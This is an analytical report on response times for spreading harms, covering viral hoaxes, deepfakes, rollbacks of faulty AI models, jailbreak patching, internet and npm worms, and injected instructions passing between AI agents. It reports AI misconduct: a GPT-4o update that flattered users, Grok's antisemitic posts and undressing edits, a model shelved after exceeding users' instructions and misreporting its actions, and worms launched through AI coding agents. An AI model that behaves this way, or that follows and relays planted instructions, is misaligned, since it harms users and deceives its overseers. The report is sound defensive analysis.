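| Soon after 9:30 | US stock trading opens, and the picture begins to spread widely |
| 10:06 | The Twitter account @Deltaone shares the claim |
| 10:10 | US share prices have fallen by about 0.3% |
| About 10:13 | News of the hoax spreads, and prices recover |
| Just before 10:30 | The local fire department states on Twitter that there was no explosion |

The times for the tweet and the fall come from The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*, the recovery from DP Tribune, and the official denial from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The Russian state broadcaster RT also tweeted the claim to more than three million followers before deleting the post, according to Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*.

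Twitter would have had to detect the picture, judge it false and remove it within four minutes of the 10:06 tweet to prevent the fall in prices. The fire department responded quickly by ordinary standards, but prices had recovered about 15 minutes before its statement. Neither a removal nor a denial could return the money lost by investors who sold at the lowest point.

Rizoiu cited this incident in a University of Technology Sydney statement as a reason people had doubted that EU rules could work, and offered the 24-hour result as an answer. That answer holds for harm that builds up as people keep sharing a post, but not for a post whose first few thousand readers can do the damage by making trades based on it. The tolerable delay then depends on how fast readers act, not on the post's half-life.

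### Deepfakes and repeated uploads

In January 2024, sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The Verge reported that one post stayed up for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account that posted it. X later blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days while copies continued to circulate. Removing a post after 17 hours would meet a 24-hour limit, even one counted from publication. But each view is itself a harm to the person depicted, and a limit based on the number of views would have required X to respond within about the first hour, long before a typical review is complete.

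The other difficulty, as the search block shows, is that removing the original post leaves saved copies of an image untouched, and any of them can start a new chain with a new early burst. Schneider and Rizoiu's model accounts for these copies only if the platform catches every one on time. A platform may miss many of them. When Facebook removed false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, engagement with such claims did not fall, according to CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it*. The researchers thought one likely reason was that groups could repost what Facebook had deleted. Copies can also return after a long time. In the Reddit data of Chauhan and colleagues, chains that combined AI images with misinformation lasted 19 months on average from the first post to the last.

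The best-known case of repeated uploading involved a real video. On 15 March 2019, a gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the first 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. By Facebook's account, fewer than 200 people watched live, and the first user report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began. The original had about 4,000 views when Facebook took it down. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them during upload, before anyone could see them.

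The response to the original video was fast and its audience was small, but up to 300,000 copies got onto Facebook in one day, and others spread on sites that Facebook didn't control. Platforms block known files by comparing each upload with a digital fingerprint of the original, and users got around this by cropping the video, filming it from a screen or editing it in other ways. Fingerprints help even less when a chatbot produces a new image for each request, as xAI's Grok has done, because there is no earlier file to match.

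Blocking at upload takes almost no time, so its effect is limited by the share of copies it catches. Facebook's figures imply that it blocked roughly 80% of the copies it found. Copying dies out if the share blocked exceeds 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of further copies each copy would otherwise have led to. Blocking 80% is therefore enough only if R₀ is below five.

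## How fast can a company correct or withdraw a model it hosts?

Unlike a platform that has to find every copy of a video, a company that hosts a faulty model can stop all further bad answers with one change. Until then the harm usually grows at a steady rate. If N people use the model each day and each receives an average of r harmful answers a day, the total after T days is

H = N · r · T.

If a model has 100 million daily users and gives one harmful answer per 10,000 users a day, it gives 10,000 harmful answers a day. If a correction takes four days, the model gives 40,000 harmful answers in that time. Each hour saved in detection or repair prevents about 417.

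A partial fix can be worth more than a perfect one that comes later. Suppose that after T₁ days the company installs a filter that blocks a share c of the harmful answers, and completes the repair T₂ days after that. The total is then

H = N · r · [T₁ + (1 − c) · T₂].

If the filter arrives after one day and blocks 80% of harmful answers, and the repair is complete after four days, users receive 16,000 harmful answers. With no filter and a perfect repair after two days, they would receive 20,000.

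Detection time depends on how often people report bad answers. Suppose one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to a report, and staff recognise the pattern after 20 reports. The model will have given about 20,000 harmful answers by then, however many users it has. If it gives one harmful answer a day for every 10,000 users, this takes two days with 100 million users and 200 days with one million. The company can reduce the number of harmful answers before detection by making reports more likely or by using monitoring software that needs fewer cases to detect the pattern. After detection, each day of delay in correcting or withdrawing the model adds 10,000 harmful answers at the larger service and 100 at the smaller one.

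By the same arithmetic, a trial on a small share of users can miss a rare fault. A two-day trial on 1% of the 100 million users would produce about 200 harmful answers, but there is an 82% chance that nobody would report any of them.

### What sets the speed of each measure

| Measure | What the company changes | What mainly sets the speed |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The system prompt, a text that the model receives before each conversation | Writing the text and checking its side effects |
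| Filter | A separate program that checks requests and answers | Whether a suitable filter exists or staff must train and test one |
| Feature switch | One function, such as image editing, for some or all users | Whether engineers built the function so that it can go off alone |
| Return to an earlier version | The whole model | Moving all traffic to the old model without breaking the service |
| Full withdrawal | All access to the model | The number of access routes, including other companies that resell it |

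Giving the model new instructions is often the quickest measure and the least certain, since the model may not follow them. Full withdrawal is certain and needs no diagnosis, but it stops every harmless use. The measures between these two need preparation. A company can return to an earlier version only if it has kept one that still works with the rest of its software, and it can switch a feature off for one group of users only if it knows who belongs to that group.

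### Four cases, stage by stage

The times below come from the companies' own accounts and from news reports.

| Case | Start | First warning | Decision | Full effect | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flattering GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch; fault clear by 27 April | 27–28 April | About 29 April | Detection |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025, about 11 pm Pacific time | Morning of 8 July | 8 July | About 3 pm on 8 July, on X only | Probably detection |
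| Grok's sexualised image editing | 29 December 2025 | 5 January 2026 at the latest | 9 January for a first limit | 14 January, on X only | Probably decision |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 11 June at the latest | 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | About 10 pm the same day | Detection, up to two days |

The technical work does not seem to have been the slowest step in any of these cases. Faster switches alone would have saved hours, or a day at most.

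After an update, GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on a Thursday, finished on Friday and watched early use for two days. By Sunday the fault was clear. Staff changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

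OpenAI was misled by a small trial in which users liked the new version, and it had no test for flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. People rarely complain about an answer that pleases them, so flattery produces few reports even when it is common.

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update and its reversal each started at midday and moved users over at a steady rate, the total exposure was equivalent to the whole user base having the updated model for four days. Three of those days came before the new instructions on Sunday night. Even if the instructions had stopped all harm from then on, they would have cut the total by only a quarter.

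**Grok's antisemitic posts.** Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users from its own account on X. In July 2025, an update caused it to follow outdated instructions, and it praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI staff noticed the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. If they noticed at 8 am, they took nine hours to detect the problem, mostly overnight in California, and another seven to decide what to do and act.

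xAI froze Grok's account on X, but users could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI also had to remove the published posts separately. About three hours after the freeze, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted the company as saying it was still working to remove them.

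A lasting repair was harder. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours working on the system prompt without success because the problem was in the underlying model, and he pointed to the next model as the remedy (Maginative reproduces his post). After Grok denied the Holocaust in May 2025, xAI had promised to stop anyone from changing the prompt without review, but this did not prevent the July fault. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what had come of those checks. The July fault came through other code that brought old instructions back, so a review limited to prompt edits might have missed it.

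On 29 December 2025, X gave users a Grok tool that could alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. X limited the tool to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to Newswav. Users were misusing a working feature, and three groups estimated the volume of misuse.

| Estimate | Period | Share of Grok's images | Sexualised images | Per hour |
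|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | 65% | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| The New York Times | 9 days | At least 41% | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours | – | 160,000 | 6,700 |

The first estimate extrapolates from a sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok made, and includes about 23,000 images of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) counted more cautiously and included only images of women. Oh's hourly figure appears in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), which also reports that requests had been increasing since late December. The rate was therefore not constant, so an early switch-off would have prevented more images than the average rate implies.

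Slow detection can't explain most of the delay, because Grok was posting the images publicly on its owner's platform. On 5 January, the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 of the images. X introduced its first limit four days later. At the hourly rates in the table, Grok made another 640,000 to 1.1 million sexualised images in those four days.

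The first limit reduced the number of people who could use the tool but didn't change what it would do for them. The second applied to X, while the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that India demanded a review of Grok's technology and Indonesia blocked all access to the chatbot.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which has strong hacking skills. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with US officials on 11 June.

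| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials try for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a written order |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access |

Most of these times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic withdrew two models, one of them used by hundreds of millions of people, less than five hours after receiving a written order. This is probably the best available measurement of how fast a company can fully withdraw a model at that scale.

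The order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. If it had been able to block only some users, it could have kept the models running for many Americans. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's other models stayed available.

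Sources disagree about how much harm the withdrawal prevented. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that a prompt fix or pause would have avoided the order. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in a low estimate of the danger, but outsiders can test its comparison with other models.

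Quick withdrawals continued later in 2026. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) described a week that summer in which large technology companies withdrew AI features within days of launch. In September, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, the model had gone beyond users' instructions and given inaccurate accounts of what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and then needed about five days to reverse it. When a company acts on such doubts before launch, T and the harm are both zero for the public.

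### What withdrawal cannot undo, and what it costs

Correcting a model stops new bad answers but does not retract those already given. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may act on the reply within minutes, and a flattering model may already have encouraged somebody to leave a job. Images and code can keep spreading after the company withdraws the model that produced them. The steady-flow formula therefore counts harmful outputs, not the damage each one does later.

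A provider that keeps customers' data could in principle find the people who received a dangerous answer and warn them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study misuse, and it acknowledges that this is a drawback for customers who want privacy.

Withdrawing a model also disrupts everyone who used it safely. When Fable 5 went offline, running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model, according to The State of AI. Paying businesses had no notice period, and Amazon's cloud service had to revoke access for its own customers. Taking the models down took an evening, but the suspension lasted 19 days by McCann's (2026) count in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. McCann also warned businesses that the models had come back with changed safeguards and access terms.

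The formula gives a rough test of whether full withdrawal is justified. Each day offline prevents N · r harmful answers and deprives N people of a day's use. The number of users and the length of the withdrawal cancel out, so withdrawal is justified if one harmful answer does more damage than the loss of 1/r days of use, which is 10,000 days in the example above. By this test, a fatal drug dose justifies withdrawal, but a wrong film recommendation clearly does not. Returning to an earlier version is far easier to justify, because users lose only the difference between the two models.

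Some users value a day's use of a model more than others do. A Chinese policy against AI services that lead to emotional dependence took effect in July 2026. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), some users who had lost chatbot companions described an "emotional void". The people most at risk of harm from a companion chatbot may also be the people a sudden withdrawal hurts most.

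### How quickly providers close new routes to misuse

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Skilled testers can find one quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). How long the provider then has to respond depends on who else knows the technique. If only a trusted tester knows it, the provider has time to prepare a careful fix. Once somebody publishes it, the number of people using it can grow from hour to hour, in which case the steady-flow formula gives too low a figure.

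The technical part of a fix can be fast. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested filters that adapt after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak, and found they blocked much of its further use. Filters based on fixed text patterns or close similarity lost more effectiveness against variants than filters built on a language model did, so the quickest patch may also be the easiest to evade.

Regular updates help against jailbreak techniques that change gradually. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) retrained a detector every week on labels it had generated itself, which cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. The detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives 100 million harmless requests a day.

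The update schedule sets a minimum delay. A technique that appears at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for a weekly update and twelve hours for a daily one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its models every 24 hours. The paper's argument that the model is safe also requires the developer to bring a rising risk back under control within a month, which the paper calls an "arbitrary stand-in" for the time a real developer would need.

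There are few real figures on how fast companies correct or withdraw the models they host. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but they set their own timetables and the public can't see how fast they respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model. Some reports may never reach anyone who could act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that its model would give guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

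The June 2026 case is one public example. Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company was also negotiating with the government during that time, so the engineering alone may have taken much less time. The new filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic has since promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. That condition matters because Anthropic and the government could not agree on severity in June. Anthropic has also drafted a five-level scale that scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and for others to find. Assessors may raise the level if no quick fix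 exists. The remaining measures are then blunt ones, such as restricting access or withdrawing the model.

Makers of ordinary software take far longer. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports security flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to fix them. Among the flaws that makers fixed, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The deadline probably influences the pace, since these medians are so close to it. Customers must then install the fix, a step that a hosted model doesn't need. Eighteen days is less than a fifth of the shortest median, but it comes from a single case in which the company's newest products were offline until it had an answer.

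A company is under less pressure of that kind when a filter blocks too much. Fable 5 launched in June with cautious biology safeguards that sent many ordinary health questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company relaxed them on 7 August, which cut these transfers by about 85% in its tests. That correction took two months, more than three times as long as the new security filter.

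## How fast must self-spreading code and AI agents be contained?

A provider can stop a faulty hosted model with one change, but no single company controls all the machines that a worm (a self-spreading program) infects. At least one worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine before anyone could respond.

### The longest response times that still work

Moore and colleagues asked how slow a defence could be and still contain a worm. They modelled their worm on Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 web servers in July 2001. The simulated internet had 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it reached. The researchers counted infections 24 hours after the start and again used the 95th percentile. They thought motivated specialists would need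 at least a day to develop and distribute a treatment. After the real Code Red, it took sixteen days for most owners to close the security hole.

The researchers compared two defences. Address blocking isolates infected machines one by one, each a fixed time after its infection. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, so a single description of the code is enough to block the worm from every infected machine. At first, they assumed that every machine on the internet took part in the defence and received each warning at the same moment.

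Address blocking held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines if the response took less than 20 minutes. The infected share rose steeply as the response time increased from 20 to 30 minutes, and with a two-hour delay the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day. Content filtering held the worm to 1% with response times of up to about two hours.

A hand calculation gives roughly the same limits. An infected machine tries 36,000 addresses an hour, and about one address in 11,900 belongs to a vulnerable machine, so at the start it infects b = 3.0 others an hour. The number of infected machines then doubles every 14 minutes (ln 2 / b), and the time limit for isolating machines one by one is 20 minutes (1/b), which matches the simulations. For content filtering, the logistic formula gives 2 hours 43 minutes for an average outbreak to grow from one machine to 1% of vulnerable machines.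 The fastest 5% of outbreaks get there within 2 hours 21 minutes from one machine, or 2 hours 2 minutes from four. The simulations started with more than one machine, so a limit of two hours is about right.

Faster worms shorten all these times in proportion. The next table uses a looser limit of 10% of vulnerable machines infected. The published figures for ten attempts a second come from CAIDA, an internet research group that Moore belonged to, and the other published figures come from Moore and colleagues. The last column applies the logistic formula to the fastest 5% of outbreaks, starting from four machines or from one.

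| Attempts per second | Doubling time | Address blocking (published) | Content filtering (published) | Content filtering (by hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 25 minutes | 3 hours | 2.8–3.1 hours |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 17–19 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 seconds | – | 2 minutes | 1.7–1.9 minutes |

The paper gives 18 minutes for a limit of 10% in one place and 1% in another. By the hand calculation, 18 minutes fits the 10% limit, while a 1% limit would allow only 12 to 14 minutes.

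The published figures for address blocking look too generous. At 100 attempts a second, a machine that stays active for three minutes infects 1.5 others. The share z of machines that such an outbreak eventually infects satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−1.5z),

the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic, which gives 58%. To keep z at 10%, each machine may infect at most 1.05 others, so the delay can be no longer than 2.1 minutes. The three minutes may be a rough reading from a graph with a logarithmic scale.

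Content filtering loses its advantage if a worm changes its code with every copy. In the extreme case, defenders need a separate description for each infected machine, and Moore and colleagues note that filtering then performs like address blocking. If the worm makes 100 attempts a second, defenders then have two or three minutes to respond instead of 18.

### What a small gap in coverage allows

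These times assume that the whole internet takes part. The researchers tested the Code Red-like worm with filters at only some networks and a response time of two hours. With filters around the customers of three quarters of all networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 20 largest network operators kept it to a minority of machines, and filters at the 40 largest kept it below 5%.

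Even the best of these arrangements, filters at the 100 largest operators, could not stop a faster worm that made 100 attempts a second from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however fast the response. They could hold a worm to 1% only if it made no more than about 30 attempts a second.

Infection reached 18% even though filters covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, because 1.1% of the paths between individual machines stayed open. The map contained 338,652 vulnerable machines, which gives b = 28 an hour at 100 attempts a second. The number of infected machines then grows about eightfold in 24 hours if 0.3% of paths stay open, but about 1,800-fold if 1.1% do.

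If only a handful of machines are infected at the start, even 1,800-fold growth reaches only a few per cent. The simulated figure is higher, probably because the open paths cluster. Filters at every network on the map still left 0.7% of machine-to-machine paths open, presumably those within a single network, where one infected machine can reach all its neighbours without passing a filter.

### Code Red and Slammer

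The real Code Red spread more slowly than the simulated one. CAIDA (2001) counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* uses a growth rate of 1.8 an hour, which means a doubling time of 23 minutes, while *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives 37 minutes. On a logistic curve with N machines and an hourly growth rate of b, new infections peak at bN/4 an hour. A peak of 2,000 a minute therefore implies a doubling time of about 31 minutes, between the two estimates. Those estimates put the threshold for isolating machines individually between 33 and 53 minutes, so the 20 minutes from the simulations is a cautious figure for Code Red.

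Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, was about a hundred times faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

The equation behind the simulations also works well for the Slammer worm. An average infected machine made about 4,000 infection attempts a second, which gives a doubling time of ten seconds for 75,000 vulnerable machines. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks. At its early rate, Slammer needed about 81 seconds to grow from one machine to 1% of the vulnerable ones. An alarm at 0.1%, or 75 machines, would have left 28 seconds to decide and act before the worm reached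 1%.

Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is fast for a human response. According to the Slammer study by Moore and colleagues, the blocking relieved the overloaded networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, since its messages were distinctive and used a type of connection that carried little essential traffic.

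Slammer contained no destructive code, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights. This disruption also alerted people to the worm. If it had stopped spreading after ten minutes, the researchers think people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### WannaCry's single switch

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry encrypted files on computers around the world and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and severely disrupted the UK's health service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

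Each new copy of the WannaCry worm first tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got a reply. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, registered it as part of his routine work tracking infected machines (Kryptos Logic, *WannaCry*, 2017). He didn't know at first that this would stop the worm.

Sources disagree about when he registered the domain. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* puts the start of the attack at 07:44 UTC and the end of the spread at 15:03, which gives a response time of 7 hours 19 minutes. Snopes (2017) puts the registration at about 6 am in California (13:00 UTC). The National Audit Office puts it in the evening, UK time.

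If WannaCry grew from one computer to 200,000 in the first of these periods, it doubled every 25 minutes on average. If the earlier registration time is used, it doubled every 18 minutes. Both figures are rough, because the outbreak may have started on many computers and the total may include some infected later. Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry* reports tens of thousands of infections an hour, which is consistent with 200,000 in seven hours. With a doubling time of 25 minutes, each extra hour of delay would have multiplied the infections about fivefold while enough vulnerable computers remained.

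A response after several hours is very late for a worm this fast. It still worked because nearly every copy checked the same web address, so nobody had to find the infected computers. Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the switch, estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the switch and infected another two to three million afterwards without encrypting their files. It based these estimates on contacts with the web address. The contacts came from about 727,000 distinct internet addresses in two weeks, but many computers can share one internet address, and a computer makes contact again each time it restarts.

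Like any single point of control, the switch could fail. Attackers flooded its server with traffic, and WannaCry could have started spreading again if the server had gone down in the first 48 hours. Some firewall operators and internet providers may also have blocked the address, which would have looked to a cautious administrator like part of the attack. Blocking it removed the protection from everyone behind that firewall. New versions of the worm with different addresses appeared about a day later, and researchers registered those addresses before the new versions could spread far.

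The infected computers were still vulnerable. Microsoft had released a fix in March, two months earlier, but owners who relied on the switch instead of installing the fix had no protection against the next worm to exploit the same flaw.

### Worms that spread slowly

A slow worm leaves more time to respond but can also delay detection. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014) analyses Conficker, which infected 430,135 machines in the study's data. An infected machine made only eight attempts a minute to infect others, few enough to avoid setting off many alarms. On average, it took more than ten million attempts at random internet addresses to produce one new infection, which would take a single machine more than two years at that rate.

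Conficker spread widely because it also searched the local network, where neighbouring computers often ran similar software and had the same weakness. A defender who watched only the traffic between networks would have seen almost none of this spread.

A flat infection count is weak evidence that a worm has been contained. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) compares laboratory tests of WannaCry versions that searched for new machines at different speeds. Most versions quickly reached their maximum number of infections and then infected nothing more. One version, which paused for 20 seconds between searches, infected very few machines until near the end of the test, when the count jumped to seven at once. The test was too small to show how fast the worm would spread on the internet.

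### Worms in software packages

Most software contains packages, pieces of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as npm, the largest for JavaScript. A package worm steals the credentials of someone who uses an infected package, then publishes infected versions of every package that person controls. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes how such worms went from novel to ordinary during 2026.

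The ChainDrop worm of 4 August 2026 has an unusually detailed timeline. An attacker took over the account of the programmer who maintains keyv, a data-storage package downloaded about 154 million times a week. Most of the times below come from *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Since the first infected release |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | An infected version of keyv appears on npm | – |
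| 09:38 | The worm infects its first package automatically | 3 minutes |
| About 09:39 | An automatic monitor alerts staff at the software company Elastic | 4 minutes |
| 10:17 | A user raises the first public alarm | 43 minutes |
| 10:39 | npm starts to remove infected versions | 64 minutes |
| About 11:15 | keyv returns to a clean version | 100 minutes |
| 13:20 | The count reaches 444 packages | 3 h 45 min |
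| 18:10 | Two infected packages are still available | 8 h 35 min |

Elastic Security Labs (2026) gives the time of its alert as about 5:39 am EST. The time in the table is based on reading "EST" as US Eastern daylight time, which applies in August. If it means standard time, the alert came an hour later than the table shows.

On the earlier reading, a machine detected the outbreak within four minutes, but the first removals came an hour later. Elastic could warn others but could not remove packages from npm. Better detection would have saved at most four of the 64 minutes. More time could be saved by getting the alert to someone who can act on it, or by letting npm's own systems suspend a suspicious release.

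Detection was much slower nine months earlier. On a Friday in November 2025, attackers began uploading packages containing another worm from the Shai-Hulud family, and a researcher found them late that Sunday, according to CyberScoop. The worm infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories (online folders of source code) in less than 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Shai-Hulud Worm Spells Trouble For npm Users* reports 1,000 new repositories every half hour, a pace that would produce 26,000 in 13 hours.

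ChainDrop grew from one package to 444 in 225 minutes, so it doubled every 26 minutes on average, which is similar to the estimates for WannaCry and Code Red. But it grew in jumps, because packages on npm often belong to groups that one organisation controls. Four such groups account for 335 of the 433 packages that the worm infected automatically, and the largest had 141. By the time removals began at 10:39, the worm had entered groups that account for nearly half of the final total.

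When a few accounts can publish so many packages, limiting what each account can do may help more than responding slightly faster. If npm had capped how many packages one account could update per hour, the worm would have needed many more accounts to reach the same total. A cap would also slow the few organisations that have good reason to publish a hundred packages at once.

The number of infected packages doesn't show how many people installed them. In *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, Muncaster (2026) adds up the normal traffic of all the packages. At its normal rate, keyv alone would have had about 1.5 million downloads in the 100 minutes before it was restored to a clean version. That is an upper limit on infected installs, because many projects keep using an older version until someone changes the setting. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's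 *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) came out two days later, too late to prevent most of the spread, though such advice could still help owners check and repair their systems.

Later outbreaks have exposed gaps in coverage. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a worm entered npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, at the same time. Removing it from one registry would have left the other as a source of new infections. The worm also started when a program ran normally, so a check made only during installation could miss it. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that earlier that month, a worm that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four releases. In the simulations, content filtering never misses a known worm, so those response times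 are best cases.

### AI coding tools and AI agents

ChainDrop also spread to people who never installed an infected package. The attacker had added settings to keyv's source code that started the worm when someone opened the folder in a common code editor or an AI coding agent. Marinho, a security researcher, thinks nobody had used AI agents' settings this way on such a scale before (*Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, 2026). In October 2026, another worm started through several AI coding assistants after taking over 42 repositories from 11 owners, according to dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), an article written with the help of AI.

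Such cases are hard to contain through a registry. After npm removes a package, copies of the source code remain on programmers' computers, and any of them can start the worm later. Marinho points out that security staff who download the code to investigate the outbreak are at risk, as are AI agents that open it. If a company uses agents to speed up its response, it has to keep them on isolated machines, or the agents may spread the worm.

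In both outbreaks, ordinary code did the spreading and the AI tools merely started it. Harm could also pass between agents as text, if one agent reads a harmful instruction, follows it and includes it in its messages to others. The same mathematics applies. If an affected agent sends m messages an hour to other agents, and a share q of the recipients adopt the instruction and pass it on, then at the start

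b = m · q.

Suppose each agent sends 60 messages an hour and 5% of recipients adopt the instruction. Then b is 3 an hour, as for the simulated Code Red, and the operator has 20 minutes to isolate each affected agent. In a group of 10,000 agents, the instruction would spread from one agent to 1% of the group in about an hour and a half. If 50% of recipients adopt it, b is 30 an hour, the operator has two minutes to isolate each one, and the instruction reaches 1% of the group in just over nine minutes.

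These figures are hypothetical, but an operator can measure the real ones before an incident. The operator can get m from message logs and estimate q by sending a harmless test instruction in a closed system, then set a message limit to match the response time. If isolating an agent takes ten minutes and half of all recipients would adopt an instruction, each agent may send no more than 12 messages an hour to other agents. That limit would hinder agents in a busy system, so lowering q with better safeguards is preferable where it works.

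A hosted model offers something similar to WannaCry's kill switch. If all the agents run on one provider's model, the provider can change or stop every one of them, including those that no monitor has flagged. But the provider would have to act much faster than companies have so far. In June 2026, Anthropic took about 4 hours 40 minutes from the written order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A harm that doubles every 14 minutes would double 20 times in that period, enough to grow from one agent to about a million. If the agents run on several companies' models, or on downloaded copies, no single provider can stop them all.

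Filtering the messages would be quicker, but an agent that summarises an instruction before passing it on may change every phrase while keeping the meaning. A filter that looks for exact wording would then have the same trouble as with a worm that changes its code, and the operator would again have to find affected agents one by one. Filters that judge meaning should work better, as they did against new jailbreaks.

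### Which responses must be automatic

The recorded outbreaks suggest where people are too slow. The next table calculates tenfold growth and the isolation limit from each doubling time.

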